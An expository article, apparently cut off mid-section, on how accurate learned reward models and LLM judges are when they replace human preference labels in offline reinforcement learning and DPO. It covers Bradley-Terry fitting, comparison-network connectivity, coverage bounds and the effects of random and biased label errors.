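# The accuracy of learned preference models that replace human judges in offline learning

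## How learned models come to answer in place of people

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from comparisons. Someone looks at two items, such as two short clips of a walking robot or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. The two items are called a pair, and the recorded choice is the pair's label. An algorithm then uses many labelled pairs to train a policy, which is the system that will act or write, such as a robot controller or a language model.

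Comparisons are useful where nobody can write down a good numerical reward. A walking robot, for example, should be fast, save energy and keep its torso upright, and *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) notes that combining such aims into a single number takes a lot of effort. Choosing between two clips is easier, but *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) states that one task usually requires hundreds to thousands of human comparisons.

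Developers therefore often train a second model to predict people's choices and let it answer most of the questions. This preference model is usually either a reward model or an LLM judge. A reward model gives each item a score and predicts that people will prefer the item with the higher score. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to pick the better of two items. A human label is a choice that a person recorded, and a model label is one that a preference model supplied (many papers write "pseudo-label" or "synthetic label").

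In offline learning, the policy trains on a fixed dataset, and nobody can ask a person about a doubtful pair or about new behaviour from the policy. There are practical reasons to accept this limit. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, note that trial and error on a physical robot can be unsafe and that an accurate simulator often does not exist. Recordings of past behaviour avoid that risk because a person only has to watch a replay.

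### From choices to scores

Most of these methods rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every item has a score $r$, and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 0.8 more than B, the probability of preferring A is 0.69, so about 31 answers in 100 should still favor B. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to every score does not change these probabilities.

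Nobody observes the scores themselves, so a neural network has to estimate them from the labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that won the comparison, $y_l$ the one that lost, $\phi$ the adjustable parameters of the network, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the dataset. A pair contributes 0.37 to the average when the network scores the winner 0.8 above the loser, and 1.17 when it scores the loser 0.8 above the winner. Training changes $\phi$ until the average stops falling. The loss treats every label as correct, so a pair with the wrong winner pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

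In robotics, each item is a segment, a short run of states and actions, and its score is the sum of the rewards that the network assigns to its steps. A single choice between two segments is therefore used to train the rewards for every step in both. The sum assumes that the reward at each step depends only on what is happening at that moment, and that all steps count equally. Kim and colleagues doubt both assumptions, since a viewer may decide based on one striking event, such as the robot flipping over. Their reward model takes earlier steps into account and learns how much weight to give each step. Robotics datasets also commonly allow ties, labeled 0.5, whereas people who compare texts usually have to pick a winner.

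### The pipeline in control

The robotics version is called offline preference-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible, and in this setting the reward has to come from preferences. *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the setting as having two datasets, a small one of paired segments with human labels and a large one of recorded behaviour without labels.

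In Shin and colleagues' procedure, an algorithm cuts short segments from stored recordings, which may come from random movement or from quite different tasks. It shows a person two segments at a time and stores each choice. It can pick the pairs at random or look for informative ones. To find an informative pair, it uses several reward models to predict which segment the person would prefer, and chooses the pair on which the predictions are most evenly split. After each round of answers, it retrains the reward models with the loss above.

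After the human judges have answered the last question, the reward model assigns a reward to every recorded transition, which is a step from one state through an action to the next state. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on these scored transitions. These algorithms usually discourage the policy from taking actions that are not in the recordings, because the data contain no evidence of where those actions lead.

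Training a reward model can take very little human work. Kim and colleagues collected between 100 and 1,000 choices per task, which for most tasks took a person no more than ten minutes. In one maze task, Shin and colleagues used 15 comparisons to train reward models for a dataset of one million transitions. Those comparisons were labelled by a scripted oracle, a program that stands in for people in simulations and labels pairs from a known reward. With so few comparisons, a reward model can easily fit its training pairs and still score other behaviour badly. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives this problem as a reason for trying to do without a separate reward model.

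Some systems also use model labels earlier, to train the reward model itself. Luu and colleagues begin with ten labelled pairs and extend the labels to 10,000 unlabelled pairs in their locomotion tasks and 50,000 in their manipulation tasks. Their method matches new video segments to labelled ones that look similar, copies the preference across, and discards pairs for which the evidence is weak. A reward model then trains on the enlarged set. *LEASE* (2024) generates the new segments itself, using a learned simulation of the environment. Its reward model labels them, and the algorithm keeps only labels with high confidence and low variance, since the reward model may get some wrong. In both designs, a wrong model label can distort the reward model, which later scores the policy's training data.

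### The pipeline in language

For language models, the items are usually two responses to one prompt, and the model labels tend to be explicit winners and losers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example. To train the LLM-jp-4 models, the developers sampled four responses to each prompt and had the openly available model gpt-oss-120b score them, with no person comparing the responses at this stage. For most prompts, the score rated helpfulness from 1 to 10, based on such qualities as relevance, correctness and depth. A separate set of safety prompts used a scale from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. Four responses make six possible pairs, so this rule keeps the pair with the widest gap in score and discards the other five.

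A reward model can also judge responses in place of people. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that fits a reward model to human comparisons, samples new responses, labels them with that model, and trains the policy on the labeled responses.

The last step is often direct preference optimization, or DPO. Before DPO, developers generally used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score while holding the policy close to a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before preference training. Rafailov and colleagues observed that this problem has an exact solution. The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

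$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. Rearranging the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

In practice $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share it, and it disappears from the difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the DPO loss, in which the policy itself plays the part of the reward model. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy in training, and let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ compare its probability for a response with that of the frozen reference. The loss is then

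$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The ratio $\rho$ exceeds 1 when training has made a response more likely. The loss falls as the policy shifts its odds towards the winner. With a smaller $\beta$, the same labels can move the policy much further from the reference. For the earlier score difference of 0.8, the odds of the winner over the loser have to rise about fivefold relative to the reference when $\beta = 0.5$, the default in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). With the 0.1 that Xiong and colleagues use, they have to rise about 3,000-fold.

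The loss also gives much more weight in the next update to pairs that the policy orders differently from the label than to pairs it already orders the same way. This speeds up learning from correct labels, but it also means that a wrong label has the most influence when the policy had the order right.

DPO pipelines often include a reward model to label the pairs, although DPO itself does not need one. The loss is the same whether a person, a reward model or an LLM judge chose the winner.

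### Offline and online training

In online training, the current policy produces new outputs, these are labeled, the policy trains on them, and the cycle repeats. Xiong and colleagues cite the early Claude and Llama 2 projects, in which crowdworkers compared outputs from new versions of the model roughly every week. The Llama 2 project started with 1.5 million publicly available comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more.

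New labels need not come from people. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), reward models and LLM judges label the pairs during online DPO. Whether a person does the labelling is a separate matter from whether the questions change with the policy, but researchers use "offline" loosely and don't always distinguish the two. Xiong and colleagues call a method offline if it collects no new human labels during training, even when the policy keeps generating text for a reward model to score. In the narrower sense, which fits the two pipelines above, the labelled dataset stays fixed while the policy trains.

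A policy trained on a fixed dataset may end up behaving in ways that no pair in the dataset represents. The pairs may also have come from a different model. Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO users often want to reuse public datasets, whose responses another model wrote. They suggest first training the reference model on the winning responses to bring it closer to the source of the data. Coverage, meaning how well the compared data include the behaviour that matters later, affects the preference model as much as the policy.

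### Labels, preferences and policies

A preference label is wrong if it disagrees with the preference oracle, the source whose answers to "which of these two is better?" are treated as the truth. Ideally, the oracle is the people whose preferences matter. Experiments often need something cheaper and more consistent, so Gao and colleagues use a large reward model, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a strong language model as its "gold-standard judge". The noise rate is the share of labels that disagree with the oracle, so the same labels can have different noise rates under different oracles. In an example from one of Kim and colleagues' maze tasks, a person comparing two clips notices which direction the robot is heading and chooses accordingly, but a scripted oracle does not account for it. A reward model that agreed with the script on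 that pair would count as accurate in a simulation, even though the person would consider it wrong.

Much of the evidence about model labels measures how often they match the label that a person gave, or would have given, to the same pair. Even a perfect match would not show whether the human label reflects what that person would prefer after more thought or with more knowledge of the subject. Kim and colleagues labelled their robot clips themselves because they expected crowdworkers to be less reliable. Human inconsistency also limits how much agreement a study can measure.

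A wrong preference label may greatly harm the policy if it concerns a choice the policy faces constantly, but it may have no effect if it concerns two behaviours the policy would never produce. Even perfect labels do not guarantee a good policy. The theoretical analysis in *OPRIDE* (2026) splits the policy's shortfall into a part due to the limited recordings and a part due to the limited number of preference questions, and more accurate answers do not fill gaps in the recordings.

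Where the errors fall also matters. Random label noise, such as a tired annotator occasionally pressing the wrong key, affects pairs regardless of their content. Gao and colleagues simulate it by reversing each correct label with a fixed probability. Systematic label error is biased in one direction on a recognisable kind of pair. Their robotics example is a simulated labeller that looks only at the last part of each clip, so it tends to favour behaviour that starts badly and ends well.

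The noise rate alone does not distinguish scattered errors from systematic ones. Two sets of 1,000 labels could each contain 200 mistakes, a rate of 20 percent, with the mistakes spread evenly in the first set and all on pairs where the worse clip has the better ending in the second. Collecting more labels helps with the scattered mistakes, because correct answers outnumber reversed ones on every kind of pair. On the pairs with misleading endings, more labels from the same source would mostly repeat the error. Real errors can also fall between these cases, for instance when a labeller mainly misjudges pairs whose true scores are close.

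## Theory of where a preference model errs

A preference model trained on human choices tends to make its mistakes on pairs whose items are nearly equal in quality and on pairs whose items the human comparisons link weakly or not at all. An example with four items is enough to show both kinds of mistake.

Suppose people compare A with B a thousand times and choose A 730 times. They also compare C with D a thousand times and choose C 730 times, but never compare A or B with C or D. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 73 percent win rate means a score difference of about 1, so scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit the answers. Scores of 1, 0, 6 and 5 fit equally well, because adding any constant $c$ to the scores of both C and D changes neither difference, so the loss stays the same. With $c = 5$, the model predicts that people would choose C over A 99 percent of the time, and with $c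 = -5$, only 1 percent of the time. More answers to the same two questions, even a million, would not show which prediction is right.

A neural network trained on these answers still scores all four items, which fixes a value of $c$. That value depends on the network's starting weights and on the features the items share.

Suppose people now compare B with C ten times and choose C seven times. This puts C about 0.85 above B, and therefore A about 0.15 above C. Extreme values of $c$ no longer fit the data. But with only ten B-C answers, the estimated difference between A and C has a standard error of about 0.7, nearly five times the difference itself, so either item could still be better. If people instead answer the B-C question a thousand times and choose C 700 times, the standard error falls to 0.10. A is still ahead by 0.15, or one and a half standard errors. The link between A and C is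 now strong, and the remaining doubt comes from how close the two items are.

A very weak link can also leave the model with no finite best fit. If C beats B 70 percent of the time and they are compared only three times, C wins all three about a third of the time, and the loss then keeps falling as $c$ grows without limit. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) cites Ford's 1957 proof that finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

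### Comparisons as a network

Han and colleagues treat the comparisons as an electrical network. Each item is a junction, and $m$ comparisons between two items act as a wire with resistance $1/m$. The effective resistance $R_{ij}$ is the resistance of the single wire that could replace the whole network between items $i$ and $j$. With high probability, and up to constant factors, the error in an estimated score difference is at most

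$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\,\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, and $\lambda_2$, the spectral gap, measures how well connected the network is as a whole. It is zero when the network is disconnected.

In the example, the resistance between A and B is 0.001. Between A and C it is infinite at first, 0.101 after ten B-C comparisons, and 0.002 after a thousand. The square root of 0.101 is about ten times the square root of 0.001, which matches the standard errors of 0.7 for A against C and 0.07 for A against B. This is only an illustration, because the theorem concerns large numbers of items. Parallel routes lower the resistance, so comparing A with D would also help to estimate how A ranks against C.

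In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) showed that when people compare every linked pair in a network the same large number of times, no method can do much better than an error proportional to the square root of the network's resistance. According to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), spreading a fixed number of comparisons over all possible pairs gives the smallest worst-case error. But Han and colleagues show that comparing a small random share of the pairs is enough when there are many items, provided that every pair has some minimum chance of selection.

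Preference data for language models rarely form a well-connected network of comparisons. A typical prompt has two responses and one comparison between them, and nobody compares responses to different prompts. A model can therefore learn about a new response only through features that the response shares with old ones.

### Directions in which the compared pairs vary

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out the simplest case of shared features. Each response has a known list of $d$ features $\phi$, and its true score is a weighted sum $\theta^* \cdot \phi$. In a language model, the features would be the outputs of the last hidden layer. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to $n$ comparisons gives an estimate $\hat\theta$ that satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

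$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average, over the compared pairs, of the outer product of the feature difference with itself. The left side is therefore the root-mean-square error in the predicted score difference on the pairs that people compared. The inequality does not bound the error on other pairs.

Suppose the features are accuracy and length, and people only compared answers of equal length. Every feature difference then has a zero in the length position, so the model can put any weight on length without changing the loss. This is another form of the constant $c$. If the lengths vary a little, the data determine the weight, but imprecisely. When the compared pairs differ in length only a tenth as much as in accuracy, the error in the weight on length is roughly ten times the error in the weight on accuracy.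 A model trained on such pairs could agree with people on nearly all of them and still be wrong when it compares a short answer with a long one.

Zhu and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. They analyse a fix called pessimism, which lowers the estimated scores of responses that the data cover poorly. Under the same assumptions about coverage, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

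### Margin and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a single bound that accounts for both near ties and weak links. It uses the margin, the difference between the true scores of the two items in a pair. The model orders a pair correctly if its error in estimating this difference is smaller than the margin. With a true margin of 0.8, any estimate between 0 and 1.6 gives the right order. An error of 0.2 in the wrong direction would reverse the order if the margin were only 0.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since an estimate of 3 for a true margin of 0.8 also gives the right order despite its large error.

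Human answers are also least informative when two items are nearly tied. At a margin of 0.1, people choose the better item 52.5 percent of the time, and it takes about 1,600 answers for that share to be two standard errors above 50 percent. At a margin of 0.8, about 28 answers are enough.

The size of the error depends on what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity. Let $f$ and $g$ be two score functions that the model could learn, and write $\Delta f$ for the difference that $f$ assigns to a pair. Connectivity is

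$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\text{Var}_{\text{test}}\,[f - g]}$$

The numerator measures how much $f$ and $g$ disagree about the pairs that people compared, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about the test responses to the same prompt. The infimum takes the worst case over pairs of functions, so a low value means that two functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons yet differ widely on the test responses.

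For a plain list of items with equal weight in the test, connectivity is the number of items times the spectral gap of the comparison network, with the comparison counts rescaled to add up to one. In the four-item example, connectivity is 0 without any B-C comparisons, about 0.02 with ten, and 0.78 with a thousand. Comparing all six pairs equally often would raise it to 2.67. Connectivity depends only on how people's comparisons are spread across pairs, and the number of comparisons enters the bound separately.

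When a preference model scores answers by a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest ratio of variation in the compared pairs to variation in the test data, across all directions in feature space. This extends Zhu and colleagues' result to account for the test distribution. For example, little variation in length among the training pairs does no harm if the test answers all have the same length.

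The accuracy of a learned score function $\hat r$ is the share of test pairs that it orders as the true score $r^*$ does. With high probability,

$$\text{Accuracy} \ \ge\ \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta r^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D \cdot \text{Comp}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\right]$$

The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least $k$. The second is an upper limit on the share of pairs where the model's error reaches $k$. A pair keeps its order if its margin is at least $k$ and the model's error on it is below $k$. $D$ is a constant. $\text{Comp}$ measures how complex the set of learnable functions is relative to the amount of data, and it shrinks as people answer more questions. Dividing $D \cdot \text{Comp}$ by $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ gives an upper limit on the mean squared error of the estimated differences.

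As a hypothetical example, suppose 90 percent of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, 70 percent have a margin of at least 1, and the limit on the mean squared error is 0.05. Choosing $k = 0.5$ guarantees an accuracy of at least $0.90 - 0.20 = 0.70$, and $k = 1$ guarantees at least 0.65. If connectivity doubles, the limit on the error halves and the better of the two guarantees rises to 0.80. If connectivity falls to a tenth, the better guarantee is 0.20, which is uninformative because it is worse than guessing.

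### Preferences that no score can fit

This bound assumes that some score function describes people's preferences exactly. Pukdee and colleagues also consider the case where none does. They show that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over the compared pairs, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between people's true choice probabilities and the model's. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training therefore finds the scores whose choice probabilities are closest to people's, with more weight on the pairs that people compared more often.

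Suppose people's preferences form a cycle, in which they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.7. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the three items equal scores and predicts 0.5 for every pair. If eight questions in ten are about A and B, the best fit matches that pair more closely at the expense of the other two. It predicts A over B with probability 0.66, but gets the other pairs backwards, predicting C over B and A over C with probability 0.58 each. More answers in the same proportions would not correct these errors.

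If the winning and losing responses come from two separate sources and are independent given the prompt, then a score exists that reproduces every choice probability. Pukdee and colleagues warn about data in which someone produces the winner by editing the loser, because the two responses are then closely dependent.

A simulation tested this result on two sets of preferences, one that followed the Bradley-Terry model and an altered one that did not. Both sets had the same best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached those best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for those that did not.

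### Tests of margin and connectivity

The other simulations by Pukdee and colleagues use 16 items, each serving as both a prompt and a response. A randomly initialised neural network defines the true scores, and a second network of the same design learns from sampled comparisons.

One experiment isolated the effect of the margin by replacing the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made the smallest gap as wide as possible. The network then learned the order much more accurately from small samples. The improvement was largest for the pairs whose true scores were closest, and it shrank as the samples grew.

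Another test kept the scores fixed and changed which responses appeared as losers. Connectivity was 3.3 when the losers came evenly from all 16 items, 0.03 when they were nearly always poor responses, and 0.006 when they were nearly always good ones. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but it was also low in some settings with high connectivity. Choosing the losers to maximise connectivity raised accuracy where the margins were already wide but made no difference where they were narrow.

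A test on real data used four simple linear reward models built on features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained on 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset. The test pairs for all four models came from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
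| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The model trained on SHP did better than the models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, despite SHP's narrower margins. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity. The other two datasets concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general requests. But the SHP model still comes second, even though SHP has higher connectivity than UltraFeedback. The PKU-SafeRLHF model also slightly beats the HH-RLHF model, with about a quarter of the connectivity.

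Comparing the four datasets can't separate these influences, because the datasets also differ in subject and in the source of their labels. The connectivity figures are doubtful as well. By definition, connectivity should be 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet for UltraFeedback it is 0.0009. This is probably because the smallest variation across thousands of feature directions is very hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs. The test labels also came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

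### Coverage in control

In offline preference-based reinforcement learning, the pairs that matter most involve the behaviour of a good policy, but the recordings may contain little of it. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of choosing which trajectories, or whole runs of states and actions, to show people. The first, Shin and colleagues' procedure, uses pairs of recorded trajectories, and the second uses trajectories simulated in a learned model of the environment.

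In both cases, the algorithm learns a transition model from the recordings and a reward model from the answers. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case value across all the transition and reward models that remain plausible. For questions about recorded trajectories, the gap in value between the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is, with high probability, at most

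$$H R_{\max}\, C_T \sqrt{\frac{L_T}{N_o}} \;+\; 2\alpha\kappa\, C_R \sqrt{\frac{L_R}{N_p}}$$

The first term accounts for not knowing the environment. $H$ is the length of a trajectory, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, and $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions. $L_T$ and $L_R$ contain constants and logarithms that grow with the complexity of the models. The transition concentrability coefficient $C_T$ measures how much worse the transition model can be on the optimal policy's path than on the recordings. It is at most the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the recordings. If the optimal policy spends 20 percent of its time on a pair that makes up 1 percent of the recordings, the largest ratio is at least 20.

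The second term comes from not knowing the reward, and $N_p$ is the number of questions people answered. The factor $\kappa$ is large when the logistic curve is nearly flat somewhere in the range of possible rewards, because large differences in reward then hardly change people's answers. It is about 5 when $R_{\max} = 1$ and about 22,000 when $R_{\max} = 10$. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 for random questions and at most 1 when the algorithm selects the pairs with the greatest uncertainty.

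$C_R$ is the reward concentrability coefficient. To define it, Pace and colleagues take all the reward functions that are still plausible after the answers so far. For a pair of trajectories, $u(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ is the largest disagreement among those functions about the probability that a person would prefer the first. Then

$$C_R = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1 \sim \pi^*,\ \tau_2 \sim \text{reference}}\,[u(\tau_1,\tau_2)]}{\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\tau_2 \sim \text{recordings}}\,[u(\tau_1,\tau_2)]}$$

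$C_R$ divides the remaining uncertainty about how the optimal policy's trajectories compare with a fixed reference set by the remaining uncertainty about recorded pairs. If plausible reward functions differ by 0.02 on recorded pairs and by 0.4 when one trajectory comes from the optimal policy, $C_R$ is 20. Because the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N_p}$, the bound requires 400 times as many answers to guarantee the same error as with $C_R = 1$.

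A small test environment in the same paper shows how this happens. It has five states, one of which carries a penalty, and both recorded trajectories pass through that state. Because the penalty counts against both, people's choices between them reveal little about it. The optimal trajectory avoids the penalty, but training a reward model on the recorded pairs gives it hardly any evidence that avoiding the penalty is better.

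Simulated trajectories can include the missing route. For every reward function that is still plausible, the second strategy finds the best policy under a pessimistic version of the transition model. With high probability, this set of candidates includes the policy that would be best in the simulation if the true reward were known. The algorithm then picks the two candidates whose trajectories the plausible reward functions disagree about most, simulates both, and asks a person to choose. Since these are the most doubtful comparisons within the set, the doubt that remains about the best candidate cannot exceed the doubt about the pairs that people see. The ratio that $C_R$ measured is now at most 1, and the second term of the bound shrinks to

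$$2\kappa \sqrt{\frac{L_R}{N_p}}$$

The first term stays the same, including $C_T$. If the recordings lack good behaviour, the simulation of that behaviour may be wrong, and people may answer questions about events that could not happen. Pace and colleagues still found that the second strategy needed fewer questions in their simulated tasks.

How much coverage offline learning needs depends on the form of the reward. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) allow the reward to depend on the whole trajectory. Their bound requires the recordings to cover the target policy, and they prove that this requirement is unavoidable. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from this that learning offline from preferences is strictly harder than learning offline from observed rewards,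 where covering individual steps is enough.

The difference can be very large. For example, a task might have 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the recorded actions might be chosen at random. At any given step, half of the recordings then contain the optimal action, but only about one in a million contains the whole optimal sequence.

Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that the milder requirement is enough under further assumptions, chiefly that a trajectory's total reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. In the 20-step task, their bound involves a coverage factor of 2. They also prove that the assumption about sums matters. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step succeeds, and the data record only success or failure, the number of trajectories a learner needs may double with each added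 step. The Preference Transformer paper suggests that people may judge a robot clip by one striking event, which may be closer to this harder case.

Poor coverage also affects language models trained by DPO. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) divide the variation in the target policy's responses by the variation in the responses that people compared, for each direction in feature space. The largest of these ratios is the coverage factor, which in the linear case is essentially the inverse of connectivity. They prove that the worst-case error of any method that uses only comparisons from the initial policy is at least proportional to the coverage factor divided by the number of comparisons. Collecting new comparisons of the policy's own responses as it improves would lower the factor with each round, but this is impossible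 with a fixed dataset.

### Pairs that look alike to the model

A reward model can represent two responses almost identically even when they differ greatly in quality. For example, people who run a program and a copy with one wrong character will agree on which is better, so the true margin is wide. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry loss corrects mistakes on such pairs only weakly.

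Most language reward models turn each response into a vector $h$, its representation, and compute the score as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. For the weights of that final sum, the size of the correction from one pair is exactly

$$\big|1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big| \cdot \|h_w - h_l\|$$

where $w$ marks the winner and $l$ the loser. The first factor measures how wrong the model is about the pair, and the second is the distance between the two representations. For the rest of the network, a multiple of the same product is an upper limit, provided that the network is reasonably smooth. Consider two pairs that a model misorders by 0.8 each, so that the first factor is 0.69 for both. If the representations are 20 units apart in one pair and 2 in the other, the corrections to the final weights have sizes 13.8 and 1.4.

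Xie and colleagues found that, among pairs on which a model was about equally wrong, the corrections still grew with the distance between the two answers' representations. In RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs, where a single mistake can make an answer worthless, had the closest representations and received the smallest corrections on average.

Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's contribution to the loss by its representation distance, relative to a running average. They tested it on two small language models, each with two datasets of 80,000 pairs, and report gains of more than 5 percent on the reasoning part of RewardBench. They expect close pairs to be informative in carefully curated data. In noisier data, some close pairs will be real ties with near-random labels, and NormBT would give those labels more weight too.

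### What the bounds leave open about a given network

A worst-case bound covers every function that a model could learn, but training produces only one. In the four-item example, a network might rank C correctly against A because C shares an informative feature with B. Pukdee and colleagues explain the lopsided result of their simulations similarly. They say that low connectivity makes some functions hard to learn from the data, but the true score may not be one of them.

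The bounds are also far too loose to predict accuracy. One factor in $\text{Comp}$ grows exponentially with the largest score difference the model can express. It is about 10 if differences never exceed 2, but more than 6,000 at 8.8, the smallest average margin in the table above. With a factor this large and the measured connectivities, the guaranteed accuracy falls below zero for all four datasets, although measured accuracy on them was between 74 and 82 percent. The theory can help identify which kinds of pairs to distrust, but not how many of them a particular reward model gets wrong.

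The theorems also assume that training finds the best-fitting function and that the labels follow the preferences one wants to learn. When a reward model or an LLM judge supplies the labels, a second model trained on them converges towards the labeller's preferences, including their systematic errors.

It is also hard to check where a given network stands because, as Pace and colleagues note, $C_T$ and $C_R$ each depend on an entire class of functions. Pukdee and colleagues suggest calculating connectivity for linear models on the network's own features, which is feasible. The result is an upper bound on the connectivity of any richer class that includes those linear models, so it can show that the richer class has poor connectivity but not that it has good connectivity.

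## Theory of what wrong labels do to a policy

Random label errors weaken the preferences in the data without changing their order, whereas errors that lean one way change which policy looks best.

### Random flips

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability $p$, and some fault reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the pair contains. The dataset shows A as the winner if a person chose A and the label survived, or if the person chose B and the label flipped. The probability of this is

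$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the item that people prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons, but its lead is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. The standard error of a recorded share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. This multiple is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10 percent, 6.25 at 30 percent and 25 at 40 percent.

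If people choose A over B 90 percent of the time, the true score difference is 2.20. If 30 percent of the labels are flipped, A wins only 66 percent of the recorded comparisons, and DPO's target score difference falls to 0.66. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy should raise the odds of A over B 81-fold relative to the reference model, but the target under the flipped labels is less than a fourfold increase.

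Flips also shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, so the labels no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For three items with scores of 2, 1 and 0, flipping 30 percent of labels reduces the score difference between neighbours from 1 to 0.37. The difference between the first and last items falls from 2 to 0.63, but the two differences between neighbours add up to about 0.75. No set of scores can match all three differences, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs people compared most often.

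### Errors that lean one way

*ABC-Align* (2026) models a biased labeller by adding a fixed wrong direction to the weights of the true score. For example, suppose people score answers by quality alone, while an LLM judge also adds half a point for every 100 words. If answer A is one point better in quality than answer B but 300 words shorter, people choose A 73 percent of the time. The judge scores A half a point below B, so it chooses A only 38 percent of the time.

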